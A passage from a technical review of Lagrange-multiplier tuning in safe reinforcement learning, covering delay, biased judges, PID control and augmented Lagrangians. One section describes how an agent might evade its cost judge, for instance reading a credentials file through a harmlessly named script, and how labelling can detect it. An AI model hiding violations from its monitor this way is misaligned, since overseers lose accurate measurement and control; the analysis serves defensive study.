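In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) update the multiplier after every episode, so each batch is a single episode. Their policy has fixed weights and adapts to a new task using the history in its context. During deployment, the multiplier makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. After each episode, λ changes by λ_max times the excess cost, divided by the largest budget in the environment's range, and is kept between 0 and λ_max.

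The steps in λ are large. In the paper's version of Ant, where the robot must stay below a hidden speed limit, the largest budget is 15, and episodes that broke their budget exceeded it by about 12 on average. An excess of that size moves λ by 80 per cent of its range. The loop can tolerate this better than a training loop could, because the new λ changes the agent's behaviour in the next episode, without waiting for policy updates.

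Compared with the same model at λ = 0, the multiplier lowered the average cost in four of five environments, from 14.28 to 11.80 in the best case, a navigation task with a simulated car. In Ant, the fifth, it raised the average cost from 3.54 to 4.08. The share of Ant episodes over budget still fell, from 21.0 to 18.4 per cent, but the average excess in those episodes rose from about 7 to about 12. The experiments don't isolate the cause. Two possible causes are the multiplier, which jumps after every bad episode, and the cost predictor, which covers only the next step and misses later costs.

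Updating λ after every episode would be even noisier for the coding agent, because its cost is either 0 or 1 and the standard error of a single episode is 22 percentage points. With K_I = 0.5, one violation would raise λ by 0.475, nearly twice its correct value of 0.25, and it would take 19 episodes without a violation to undo the increase. The increases and decreases balance at a violation rate of exactly 5 per cent, so the rule is right on average, but λ would almost never be near its correct value.

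### Where the delay comes from

Agent episodes vary greatly in length. When *Heddle* (2026) measured completion times in the training of a coding agent, the slowest episode took more than four times as long as the median. *RollArt* (2025) describes two clusters of production tasks, one with fewer than 5 turns and the other with more than 10. A trainer that waits for every episode before it updates the policy leaves much of its hardware idle. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites this idle time as the reason for asynchronous training, in which some processors keep generating episodes while others update the policy.

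Asynchronous training uses episodes from older versions of the policy. An episode's staleness is the number of updates between the version that produced it and the version that trains on it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates that occur while an episode is running from those that occur while the finished episode waits in a pool, and finds that greater staleness slows early learning. Staleness also means that the measured cost used to update the multiplier reflects how the agent behaved several updates ago.

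Staleness varies between systems. Wang and colleagues set average staleness at 1 or 1.5 updates. In their fastest configuration at 1.5, an update took about 1.3 hours, less than the average episode, so some staleness was unavoidable. The trainer also made three updates in a row before it sent new weights to the processors that generate episodes, so a multiplier in this system would change three times before any episode could reflect the first change.

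Individual delays can be much longer than the average. In *AGAR* (2026), a system in which a language model improves a population of programs, the lag between starting an attempt and using its result averaged about six population updates with eight parallel slots, but reached 22. *COPC* (2026) reports gains at a staleness of 64 steps from a method that corrects for old data. Such methods correct the policy gradient, but the measured cost still reflects older policies unless the trainer also reweights the costs to estimate the current policy's cost.

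### What delay does to the loop

The two-number model needs only one change to include delay. As before, x is the excess of the violation rate over the limit and y is the distance of λ from its correct value. If the cost arrives τ updates late, the rules are:

x(k + 1) = (1 − ηκ) x(k) − η y(k)

y(k + 1) = y(k) + K_I x(k − τ)

Trying solutions in which both variables grow as zᵏ gives the characteristic polynomial:

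z^τ (z − 1)(z − 1 + ηκ) + ηK_I = 0

The loop settles only if every root has an absolute value below 1. For η = 0.1, κ = 1 and K_I = 0.5, a delay of one update gives:

z³ − 1.9z² + 0.9z + 0.05 = 0

One root is −0.050, which dies out at once. The three roots multiply to −0.05, so the other two, 0.975 ± 0.217i, multiply to 0.998 and have an absolute value of 0.999. The loop is barely stable, and a swing takes about 600 updates to halve. With a delay of two updates the equation becomes:

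z⁴ − 1.9z³ + 0.9z² + 0.05 = 0

The largest roots are now 0.996 ± 0.209i, with an absolute value of 1.018, and the swings grow. The highest stable K_I falls with the delay:

| Delay in updates | Highest stable K_I | Swing at K_I = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | halves in 27 updates |
| 1 | 0.51 | halves in about 600 updates |
| 2 | 0.35 | doubles in 39 updates |
| 5 | 0.18 | doubles in 15 updates |

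For short delays, the limit is roughly κ/(τ + 1). At a delay of 64 updates, it is about 0.02, which is so low that λ would hardly move during a typical language-model run.

Updating λ before the policy reduces the effective delay by one update. The polynomial for this order with a delay of τ is the same as the one above with a delay of τ − 1, so a trainer that updates λ first can use a cost that is one update late and still have the damping in the table's first row. Other delays in the loop add to τ. If the trainer calculates R − λC when an episode starts or ends, rather than when it trains on that episode, λ is stale too, and τ is the age of the cost plus the age of λ. A system that stores R and C separately avoids the delay in λ by applying the current value when it trains on the episode.

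A lower policy learning rate does not solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) argues that staleness and learning rate together determine whether asynchronous training is stable, since the learning rate sets how far the policy moves during the lag, but this concerns only the policy. In the two-number model with a delay of one update, halving the policy's step size leaves the highest stable K_I unchanged at 0.51, because a slower policy also takes longer to respond to λ. A developer who tunes staleness and learning rate for a stable policy still has to choose K_I separately.

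An early warning could in principle compensate for a cost signal that arrives late. Tetteh and Fleming tried to get one from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. They scored images from the simulation against descriptions of an imminent crash and added the average score to the multiplier update. On the racing track this had a negligible effect on λ, and no CLIP score rose in the 40 steps before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming observe that even an informative score would have lost much of its value, because averaging over a whole update discards the order of events.

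Long episodes can distort the measured cost as well as delay it. Wang and colleagues' system discards an episode if the overall time limit runs out before it has a valid score. This removed only 0.87 per cent of episodes for the 122-billion-parameter model, but for a much larger model, the slowest attempt ended at that limit in 38 per cent of the tasks with complete timing records. Long episodes give an agent more chances to violate the constraint. Suppose a trainer discards 5 per cent of episodes, 20 per cent of which contain violations, and the true overall violation rate is 5 per cent. The remaining episodes then show a rate of 4.2 per cent, and increasing the batch size would not reveal the difference.

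### When the judge is wrong on average

A judge that misses violations or raises false alarms also biases the measured cost. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of violating episodes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If the true violation rate is 5 per cent, the measured rate is 0.90 × 5 + 0.05 × 95 = 9.25 per cent on average. A larger batch would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be 4.25 percentage points too high on average.

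A judge with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, which many developers would consider good, turns a 5 per cent limit into a limit of zero. An agent with no violations has a measured cost of 5 per cent, so λ rises until the agent commits no violations, even if it completes fewer tasks as a result. A lenient judge lets the true violation rate exceed the limit. If it detects 60 per cent of violations and raises no false alarms, the loop settles at a true rate of 8.3 per cent.

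When a judge checks every step, false alarms accumulate over the episode. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per step, the judge flags 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 9.5 per cent of clean 100-step episodes and 26 per cent of clean 300-step episodes. To flag only 1 per cent of clean 100-step episodes, it needs a rate of about 0.01 per cent per step, and checking that a judge is this accurate takes tens of thousands of labelled steps. The bias grows with episode length, so an agent can lower its measured cost by taking fewer steps without becoming safer.

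If the detection rate s and the false-alarm rate f are known, the trainer can correct the measured rate m:

true rate = (m − f)/(s − f)

For the judge above, (0.0925 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) gives 0.05 again. But f is hard to estimate precisely enough. An estimate from 200 clean episodes with human labels has a standard error of 1.5 points, which causes an error of about 1.7 points in the corrected rate. Unlike sampling error, this error stays the same in every batch until someone labels more episodes.

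### Three ways the loop can end

Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, works out what a biased cost does to the multiplier. Write h for the true violation rate under a policy and b for the bias, the measured rate minus the true one. Han's Proposition 1 states that if λ stops moving, the loop is in one of three states:

- interior: λ lies between 0 and λ_max, and h = d − b
- inactive: λ = 0, and h ≤ d − b
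- saturated: λ = λ_max, and h ≥ d − b

A multiplier between its bounds can stay constant only if the measured rate equals d. A multiplier at zero stays there if the measured rate is at or below d, and one at the cap stays there if the measured rate is at or above d. Substituting h + b for the measured rate proves the three cases. In each case, the developer's limit is in effect d − b.

If the bias is large and positive, d − b falls below any rate that a policy can reach. λ then climbs to its cap, and λ_max rather than the limit determines the agent's behaviour. A large negative bias makes the constraint inactive. In the formula, b is the bias under the final policy. For the judge in the example, b is 4.25 points at a violation rate of 5 per cent but 5 points at zero. A developer who subtracted 4.25 points from the limit would therefore expect the agent to settle at 0.75 per cent, but it would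 settle at zero. The proposition covers only resting points. It ignores noise and does not show that the loop will come to rest.

These conditions don't depend on how well the judge ranks episodes. Developers often evaluate a judge by the probability that it scores a randomly chosen bad episode above a randomly chosen good one, but a judge can do perfectly on that test and still get the average cost badly wrong.

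### Han's experiments with a biased score

Han tested this with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model, which learned to refuse harmful requests about images while still answering harmless ones. Two constraints limited the rates of harmful help and unnecessary refusals to 10 per cent each. Each constraint had its own multiplier, with K_I = 0.5 and a cap of 10. A frozen 4-billion-parameter model scored the responses with a probability of harm or refusal. Training lasted 80 updates of 32 responses each.

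This scorer ranked harmful responses well but overstated refusals. On harmless requests it gave an average refusal probability of 0.18, while an independent language-model judge found refusals in 2 per cent of the responses. The bias of 0.16 exceeds the limit of 0.10, so no policy could satisfy the constraint. The refusal multiplier λ rose to about 2.8 by the end of training, although judged over-refusal was still 2 per cent. The update rule predicts a similar rise, since an apparent excess of 0.08 at K_I = 0.5 adds 0.04 per update, or 3.2 over 80 updates. At that rate λ would have needed 250 updates to reach its cap, so the run shows λ rising towards saturation but ends before it gets there.

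The unnecessary pressure against refusing worked against the limit on harmful help, because the model avoids harm by refusing. On 1,037 adversarial prompts not used in training, the model trained with standard GRPO and no constraints gave harmful responses to 8.9 per cent. The model trained with the two constraints and the uncorrected scores did so for 7.6 per cent.

Han corrected the scores with an isotonic map, a step function that never decreases. The map groups neighbouring scores and replaces each score with the share of responses in its group that the judge labelled as harmful or as refusals. About 200 labels for each question reduced the bias to about 0.01. With calibrated scores, the refusal multiplier stayed near zero and harmful responses fell to 4.8 per cent. The harmful response rate was lower than with standard GRPO in all three training runs, and the 95 per cent confidence interval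 for the average difference was 3.2 to 5.1 points. Over-refusal on 100 held-out harmless requests rose from 1.3 to 4.0 per cent, within the limit. Both constrained results come from a version of GRPO that standardises reward and cost separately, because ordinary group standardisation cancels the multiplier.

The map replaces only the scores used in the penalty and the multiplier update. The reward still uses the original scores, because a step function gives many different responses the same value, which leaves GRPO fewer differences to compare within a group. In a test with another scorer, Jev, applying the map to the reward as well raised the share of harmful responses from 5.7 to 7.0 per cent.

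Changing only the refusal limit did not work as well as full calibration. In a single run with unscaled advantages, raising the limit from 0.10 to 0.26 to offset the bias brought the refusal multiplier to zero, but harmful responses stayed at 9.5 per cent, compared with 7.1 per cent with full calibration. The harm scores also had an error early in training, which changing the refusal limit could not correct.

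The cleanest test of the proposition changes the average score without changing the ranking. Raising every probability to the power 0.3 inflates it, and raising it to the power 3 deflates it. Han applied both to the scores from Jev in the penalty and the multiplier update, and ran each version three times:

| Scores used for the constraint | End state | Held-out harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| inflated (power 0.3) | saturated, with both multipliers at 10 | 7.1% |
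| unchanged | interior | 7.5% |
| calibrated with an isotonic map | interior | 5.8% |
| deflated (power 3) | inactive, with both multipliers at 0 | 12.2% |

Each version reached the same state in all three of its runs. The deflated scores did the most harm because they removed the constraint entirely, while a developer watching the measured cost would have seen it well below the limit. Saturation did better than the unchanged scores here, but partly by luck, because both multipliers were at the same cap and their ratio happened to suit the task.

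These results are strong evidence that bias determines where the multiplier goes, but they come from a narrow setting. The model gave single responses of fewer than 400 tokens, so there were no long episodes, tool calls or stale data. The labels for the map came from the same language-model judge that measured the results. However, a map fitted to another model's labels did nearly as well (6.6 per cent harmful responses, compared with 6.1 per cent, under unscaled advantages), and one human annotator mostly agreed with the judge on 200 responses.

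Eighty updates may also have been too few for the loop to settle. In one calibrated run, the judge flagged only 3.2 per cent of responses from the last 20 updates as harmful, below the limit of 10 per cent. Calibrated runs ended with harm multipliers averaging about 2, but if a multiplier had settled at a positive value, the harm rate would have been at the limit. The multiplier had probably overshot and not yet come down, which may explain part of the fall in harmful responses.

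A remaining bias of 0.01, or one percentage point, is small relative to a 10 per cent limit, but it would be a fifth of the coding agent's 5 per cent limit and twice a 0.5 per cent limit.

### When training changes the bias

A calibration made before training can become outdated as the policy changes. Han found that the bias of the refusal score stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 in every quarter of a run, but the bias of the harm score changed as the policy did. The scorer understated harm by 0.24 early in training, although its average error over the whole run was only 0.02. Han therefore fitted the calibration map to responses from every stage of an earlier, unconstrained run. This helps only while the constrained policy behaves in ways the earlier policy also did.

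A policy may also learn to exploit the judge. The penalty λC falls as much when the agent violates its permissions in a way the judge misses as when it stops violating them. Training favours both changes, and more strongly when λ is high. A coding agent might read the credentials file through a script with a harmless name, or bury the action in a long series of routine commands. Han's experiments show that the bias can change during training, but they do not show a policy learning to deceive its scorer.

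If the agent did exploit the judge, the multiplier would make the problem worse. Suppose the agent's violations change so that the judge detects 50 per cent of them instead of 90, with no false alarms. At a true violation rate of 5 per cent, the measured rate drops from 4.5 to 2.5 per cent. λ falls because the agent appears to be well within its limit. The smaller penalty then allows violations to increase until the measured rate reaches 5 per cent, when the true rate is 10 per cent. On a training chart, the agent would appear to have learned to satisfy the constraint with little loss of reward.

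Regularly labelling new episodes can reveal a drop in the judge's detection rate, provided that the sample includes episodes the judge did not flag. For the judge with 5 per cent false alarms, 200 unflagged episodes contain about one missed violation if the detection rate is 90 per cent, and about five if it has dropped to 50 per cent. The two cases can be distinguished, but not reliably from a single sample, and each check requires carefully reading 200 long transcripts.

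## PID control of the multiplier

Dual ascent sets λ from the sum of past excesses alone, so λ is still high after the cost has fallen. Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control keeps that sum as its integral term and adds two faster terms, a proportional term for the present excess and a derivative term for the latest rise in cost. Stooke and colleagues describe PID control as one of the most widely used and studied control techniques, and believe they were the first to apply it to a learned Lagrange multiplier.

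### The algorithm line by line

The designer chooses three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D, none of them negative. The trainer stores two numbers between updates, the accumulated error I and the previous measured cost, and both start at zero. After each batch it calculates:

Δ = measured cost − d

∂ = max(0, measured cost − previous measured cost)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

It then stores the measured cost for the next update and uses λ in the policy step. With K_P and K_D at zero, these lines reduce to dual ascent.

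The proportional term, K_P Δ, raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the limit and falls to zero when the cost returns to the limit. Below the limit the term is negative, so it offsets some of the penalty from the accumulated error. The coding agent's violation rate can be at most 0.05 below the limit, so with K_P = 1 the term can lower λ by at most 0.05, but it could raise λ by as much as 0.95.

The derivative term, K_D ∂, responds only to rises in cost. If it also responded to falls, it would lower λ while the cost was coming down and slow the recovery. The term can raise λ before the agent breaks the limit, for example when the violation rate climbs from 1 to 3 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent. Because the stored previous cost starts at zero, the first update counts the agent's entire initial cost as a rise, so an agent that begins with a violation rate of 30 per cent has ∂ = 0.30.

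The floor on I prevents a period of compliance from offsetting later violations. Without it, 100 updates with no violations would bring I to −5, and the agent could then exceed its limit by 5 percentage points for another 100 updates before I became positive.

Dual ascent moves λ a little from its last value, but the PID rule calculates λ afresh each time, so λ can fall quickly. The three batches from the first worked example show the difference. They had K_I = 2 and a multiplier of 1.00 at the start, which becomes the integral part here. Suppose that the batch before them had a cost of 0.09, and that K_P and K_D are both 5:

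| Update | Measured cost | Integral part | Proportional part | Derivative part | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 1.12 | +0.30 | +0.10 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 1.16 | +0.10 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1.12 | −0.10 | 0 | 1.02 |

The integral part is what dual ascent would use as λ, and it hardly changes. The full λ falls in step with the cost. (In a real run, the higher λ in the first update would also have changed the later costs.)

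The proportional and derivative terms cannot replace the integral. When the cost is steady at its limit, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so only the accumulated error can supply the constant penalty that keeps the cost there. In the two-number model, a proportional term alone leaves the cost above the limit by λ*/(κ + K_P), where λ* is the correct multiplier and κ is the curvature of the frontier. With λ* = 0.25, κ = 1 and K_P = 1, the agent would settle at a violation rate of 17.5 per cent instead of the 5 per cent limit. Bringing the rate within one percentage point of the limit would take K_P = 24, which is too high for the loop to remain stable.

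### How the proportional term damps the loop

In Platt and Barr's equation, the policy behaves like a mass on a spring, and the matrix A supplies the friction. Stooke and colleagues worked out what happens when the multiplier also responds to the rate at which the violation changes, which is what a proportional term in λ amounts to. The friction becomes:

A + β∇g∇gᵀ

Here β is the proportional gain and ∇g is the gradient of the cost, which points in the direction the cost rises fastest. The added matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so it can add damping along that direction but can't remove any. The added damping matters most where A provides little or none, as in problems with a linear structure. A quadratic penalty on the violation has a similar effect.

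The same thing happens in the two-number model. If the policy step subtracts K_P(c − d) as well as the accumulated part of λ, the rule for the excess x = c − d becomes:

x ← (1 − η(κ + K_P))x − ηy

Now y is the distance of the accumulated part from λ*, and it still grows by K_I x per update. The only change is that κ + K_P replaces κ, so each update multiplies the size of a swing by √(1 − η(κ + K_P − K_I)). With η = 0.1, κ = 1 and K_I = 0.5, a swing takes 27 updates to halve without a proportional term and 8.5 with K_P = 1. A cycle still lasts about 28 updates, but each swing is now a tenth the size of the one before, instead of half. On a straight frontier, where κ is zero and plain dual ascent diverges at any step size in this model, the loop converges as long as K_P is larger than K_I but not so large that it causes a new instability.

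These figures apply when the trainer includes the newest batch in the accumulated error after the policy step. If it includes the batch before the step, as in the algorithm above, the time to halve falls from 13 updates to about 6.

The improvement also shows in a run that starts far from equilibrium. In the earlier example, an agent began with a violation rate of 30 per cent and λ at zero, and K_I was 0.5. The following comparison adds K_P = 1 and changes nothing else:

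| | K_P = 0 | K_P = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest λ (correct value 0.25) | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Updates with no violations at all | 10 to 26 | 10 to 16 |
| Highest violation rate after the rebound | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Cost stays within one point of the limit from | update 85 | update 35 |

With batches of 200 episodes, about 210 episodes beyond the allowance violate the constraint before the cost first reaches the limit, down from about 280. The first overshoot of λ remains large because the accumulated error still has to build up and then fall.

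A proportional term also helps when the cost arrives late. The next table shows both settings at K_I = 0.5, with the range of K_P that keeps the loop stable:

| Delay in updates | Swing at K_P = 0 | Swing at K_P = 1 | Stable range of K_P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | halves in 27 updates | halves in 8.5 updates | 0 to 19 |
| 1 | halves in about 600 updates | halves in 13 updates | 0 to 10 |
| 2 | doubles in 39 updates | halves in 29 updates | 0.5 to 6.3 |
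| 3 | doubles in 22 updates | doubles in about 320 updates | 1.1 to 4.3 |

With K_P = 1, the loop remains stable with a delay of two updates but not three. Raising K_P to 2 would make it stable at three, but the range of K_P values that stabilize the loop narrows from both ends as the delay grows. A developer who doesn't know how stale the episodes are could therefore set K_P too low or too high.

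### Noise and the upper limit on K_P

With no delay, the model is stable for any K_P below 2/η − κ + K_I/2, which is 19.25 with the values above. Above this bound, each policy step overcorrects so much that the cost jumps from one side of the limit to the other at every update, and the jumps grow. Sampling error makes large gains useless well before K_P reaches the bound.

Under dual ascent, each batch's sampling error accumulates in λ. The proportional term passes K_P times the error into λ immediately, and drops it at the next update. With 32 episodes per batch, a true violation rate of 5 per cent and K_I = 0.5, the model gives these long-run figures, ignoring the floors at zero:

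| K_P | Standard deviation of λ | Typical change in λ per update | Standard deviation of the true violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 2.7 points |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 3.9 points |

A moderate proportional gain steadies the agent even with this much noise, because it adds more damping than disturbance. λ fluctuates more from one update to the next but varies less overall. At K_P = 10, λ would vary by twice its correct value of 0.25, and the agent would be less stable than with no proportional term.

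The derivative term is more exposed to noise because it subtracts one noisy estimate from another. If the two batches are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one batch, or 5.4 points with 32 episodes. By comparison, the true cost never rose by more than 0.7 points in one update in the run with K_P = 1 above. Because the derivative term counts only rises, falls no longer cancel them, and the measured rises average about 2.2 points per update even when the policy's violation rate is constant. The integral term can offset this constant push by settling at a lower value, but the multiplier still fluctuates from update to update.

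Stooke and colleagues smoothed both the proportional and derivative terms. The proportional term used a moving average that kept 95 per cent of its old value at each update. The derivative term used one that kept 90 per cent, and compared it with its value 15 updates earlier. By the usual formula for such averages, the proportional term's smoothing reduces the sampling error to 16 per cent of a single batch's, but makes the data on average 19 updates older than the newest batch. This lag may do little harm in a run of 3,000 updates with slow oscillations. In the two-number model, however, a cycle takes only 28 updates, and with the same smoothing the swings take 25 updates to halve, only slightly fewer than the 27 needed without a proportional term.

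Lighter smoothing keeps most of the benefit. If the newest batch has a weight of 30 per cent, as in the earlier example, the swings halve in about 10 updates. The integral term should still use the unsmoothed cost.

Momentum is a poor substitute for a proportional term because it averages the integral's input over time, which delays the multiplier's response. If each multiplier step retains 70 per cent of the previous step and the step size is 0.15, the update is identical to dual ascent with K_I = 0.5 and the 30 per cent average, the combination that made the loop unstable in the earlier analysis. A proportional term makes the multiplier respond sooner. At each update it changes λ by K_P times the latest change in cost, so it starts to lower λ as soon as the cost begins to fall. This difference is consistent with the failure of momentum in the experiment by Sohrabi and colleagues.

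### What the derivative term does

In Stooke and colleagues' derivation, a derivative term weakens both the friction and the spring force, as if the policy had become heavier in the direction that changes the cost. It also adds a force that depends on the cost's curvature along the policy's path, which lets the term act predictively but may make it prone to instability.

In the two-number model, a derivative term that responds to both rises and falls in cost acts roughly like dividing the policy's step size by 1 + ηK_D. The cost changes more slowly, but oscillations take about as long to die out as they would without the term. With K_D = 1 and no proportional term, their amplitude still halves in about 27 updates. The one-way version slows only rises in cost, so it is better suited to preventing a sudden surge in violations than to ending an oscillation that has already started.

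### Results in Safety Gym

The main experiments by Stooke and colleagues compared dual ascent with PI control, which leaves out the derivative term. Both methods used PPO and the same neural networks. In a button-pressing task for the four-legged robot, they set K_I to 0.01 and ran each method at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200. Cost and return oscillated under dual ascent, and adding K_P = 1 damped the oscillations at all four limits.

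They then tested whether this depended on a particular choice of K_I. In a navigation task with the same robot and a cost limit of 50, proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 reduced most oscillations to the level of the noise for every K_I above 0.0001. Returns stayed fairly high until K_I reached about 0.1. They measured violations over a whole run by adding up the excess cost across all updates, without letting updates below the limit cancel those above it. At a comparable total, PI control achieved higher returns than any setting of dual ascent. The proportional term also reduced the total excess in three other tasks, with three different robots, as long as K_I was below 0.1. Above that, the fast integral term dominated and the two methods performed alike.

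The improvement holds across several orders of magnitude of K_I, which strengthens the evidence. However, each point averages only four runs, and Stooke and colleagues tuned their own method's gains by hand.

In a separate test on the button task, adding a derivative term removed the overshoot from both dual ascent and PI control, and made the cost approach its limit more gradually. In two other tasks, the limit was raised partway through training, from 10 to 35 in one and from 50 to 100 in the other. The cost then climbed more slowly and overshot less with the derivative term than without it. A slower climb would help a developer monitor an agent during training, because it leaves more updates in which to notice that violations are rising.

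### Mixed results in later comparisons

Later studies by other groups found a smaller advantage for PID control, or none in the final policy. Spoor and colleagues compared plain gradient updates (dual ascent), PID updates and fixed multipliers, training ten policies with each method on eight tasks, with two cost limits per task. Among methods whose average cost met the limit, gradient updates gave the highest return in 7 of the 16 settings, PID in 6 and a fixed multiplier in 2. In the remaining setting, no method met the limit. The average cost exceeded the limit in 7 settings with PID and in 4 with gradient updates. In the worst case, a navigation task with a limit of 10, the PID runs ended at a cost of 27.5, while the gradient runs ended at 9.1 but with less than a third of the PID runs' return.

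This is weak evidence against proportional control, because the PID runs used almost no proportional control. Spoor and colleagues tested a single setting, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and K_D at zero, and acknowledge that a wider search would be more informative. At that setting, an excess cost of 17.5 adds only 0.00175 to λ through the proportional term, while the fixed multipliers in their sweep ranged from 0.1 to 10. The integral term was also slow, needing about 570 updates at that excess to raise λ by 1. Its gain was 350 times smaller than the step size for gradient updates. The final cost in the navigation task may have been high simply because the multiplier had not risen far enough.

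*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger proportional gain. Its benchmark runs simulated robots on graphics processors, which made it practical to train each method ten times for 500 million steps on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. The limit was 25 throughout. The final PID policies met it in 79 per cent of the combinations of task and level, compared with 96 per cent for dual ascent.

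The percentages overstate the difference in safety. PID exceeded the limit in five combinations, but at least three of these misses were narrow, with average costs of 25.3, 26.0 and 26.1. Dual ascent often kept cost well below the limit and lost reward as a result. In the second level of a navigation task, it had a final cost of 7.3 and a reward of 16.7, compared with 25.3 and 25.6 for PID. PID did not always get more reward. On a walking task where the limit did not bind at the first level, it got about half as much as dual ascent.

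The results during training favour PID. Tomilin and colleagues averaged the excess cost over each run at the easiest level, again without letting low costs cancel high ones. PID had a smaller average excess than dual ascent on every task where either method exceeded the limit. Damping should reduce this excess, which their final-performance table does not show. Excess cost during training matters more to a developer whose coding agent can reach real systems during training than to one who trains the agent in a sealed test environment and deploys only the last version.

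PID control is harder with several constraints at once. In *LOCU*, Lim and Yoo (2026) tested PID-style multipliers as baselines for their own method. In their first set of tasks, a simulated ball, car or drone had to follow a circular path while staying inside a boundary and under a speed limit. They combined the multipliers with PPO and with TRPO, an older algorithm that more firmly limits how far each update can change the policy. The PPO versions became unstable and failed to follow the circle reliably, so Lim and Yoo dropped them from later tests. They kept the TRPO versions, but these stayed within the limits less consistently when rapidly growing multipliers destabilised the policy.

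Lim and Yoo attribute such failures to the way the Lagrangian combines the costs. The gradients of two constraints can cancel when they point in opposite directions, and their sum can be too large when they point the same way. A PID rule addresses neither problem, since each multiplier responds only to its own cost. The contrast between PPO and TRPO also suggests that whether a multiplier rule works can depend on the policy step. The PID runs were baselines in a paper that proposes a competing method, so the PID gains may not have been the best available.

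All these experiments used simulated robots, and the simulator computed the cost of every step by a fixed rule. Noise in the measured cost came from which episodes were sampled, not from a judge's errors. PID control would not correct a biased judge, because the integral term would still bring the measured cost to the limit, rather than the true cost.

### Choosing the gains

A gain has units of reward per unit of cost, so a value from one system is of little use in another. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier ten times as large. To get the same behaviour, a developer must also multiply K_P, K_I, K_D and the starting value of λ by ten. When Stooke and colleagues scaled the rewards in a simple navigation task by 0.1, 1 and 10 with the gains fixed, the three runs developed very differently.

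To fix this, they multiplied the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to the cost gradient's length, so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal weight in the policy step. The three runs then became nearly identical. This rescaling could be fragile for a coding agent that rarely violates the constraint, because small batches often contain no violations. If the trainer has no learned value function for the cost, the cost gradient for such a batch is zero, and computing the ratio means dividing by zero. A running average of the ratio would help, but the trainer would still have to skip those batches.

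The appropriate gain also depends on the unit of cost. Tomilin and colleagues set K_P to 10 but measured cost per step. For an episode of 1,000 steps, that is equivalent to 0.01 per unit of episode cost, which is still a hundred times the gain Spoor and colleagues used, though the two groups also scaled rewards differently.

When Tomilin and colleagues varied the gains on three tasks, the final cost changed little. It stayed between 24.2 and 25.2 as K_I went from 0.001 to 0.1. Lowering K_P from 10 to 1 raised the cost from 25.1 to 28.3 on one navigation task, while raising K_P to 30 left it at 25.1. Reward varied more, but without a consistent pattern across tasks, and three runs per setting are too few to find one. The clip range, an ordinary PPO setting, had a larger effect. On a block-pushing task, tightening it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward under PID control from 31 to 81, while the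 cost stayed at the limit.

Under the two-number model, a developer could choose K_P for the coding agent by comparing it with κ, the frontier's curvature, and could estimate κ from two runs with fixed multipliers. If the violation rate settles at 20 per cent with λ = 0.1 and at 10 per cent with λ = 0.2, then κ is about 0.1/0.1 = 1 in that range. Setting K_P to about 1 doubles κ + K_P compared with K_P = 0, while setting it to 10 would mainly pass sampling error into the policy step at these batch sizes. The two runs require extra episodes, and the estimate can go out of date as the agent learns new ways to earn reward.

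## Augmented Lagrangians and other ways to damp the loop

The augmented Lagrangian method adds a quadratic penalty on constraint violation to the policy's objective and still updates λ by ordinary dual ascent. PID control, by contrast, changes only how the trainer calculates λ.

### The quadratic term and the price it sets

If the cost had to equal d exactly, the trainer could subtract (μ/2)(J_C − d)² from the Lagrangian, where μ sets the strength of the penalty. With an upper limit this would be a mistake, because an agent with no violations would pay for being too safe. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a slack variable, p ≥ 0, which stands for the unused part of the limit and turns the constraint into J_C − d + p = 0. The value of p that costs the agent least is max(0, d − J_C − λ/μ). Substituting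 it gives the augmented Lagrangian for an inequality, which the policy maximises:

J_R(π) − [max(0, λ + μ(J_C(π) − d))² − λ²] / (2μ)

Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is:

∇J_R − max(0, λ + μ(J_C − d)) ∇J_C

The augmented Lagrangian replaces the factor λ in front of ∇J_C with an effective penalty, equal to λ plus μ times the current excess over the limit, but never less than zero. With λ = 0.25 and μ = 10, the coding agent's penalty per violation is 0.25 when its violation rate is at the 5 per cent limit, 0.55 at 8 per cent, and zero at 2.5 per cent or less. Under plain dual ascent, the penalty would stay at 0.25 in all three cases until the next multiplier update.

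After the policy step, the trainer updates the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + μ(J_C − d))

This update is dual ascent with K_I = μ, and the new λ equals the effective multiplier at the end of the policy step. If that step converged, the policy is already the best response to the new λ.

### How much damping it adds

The effect is clearest in the two-number model, which tracks only the violation rate and λ, when the trainer completes the policy step before each multiplier update. Each update of plain dual ascent then multiplies the error in λ by 1 − K_I/κ, where κ is the frontier's curvature, so λ overshoots if K_I is above κ and diverges if K_I is above 2κ. The augmented Lagrangian multiplies the error by κ/(κ + μ), which is between 0 and 1 for every positive μ, so λ never overshoots. With κ = 1 and K_I = μ = 10, each dual ascent update makes the error nine times as large and reverses its sign,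 while each augmented update reduces it to an eleventh. If λ starts at 0 and the correct multiplier is 0.25, the agent's violation rate under the augmented method would be 7.3 per cent after the first policy step and 5.2 per cent after the second.

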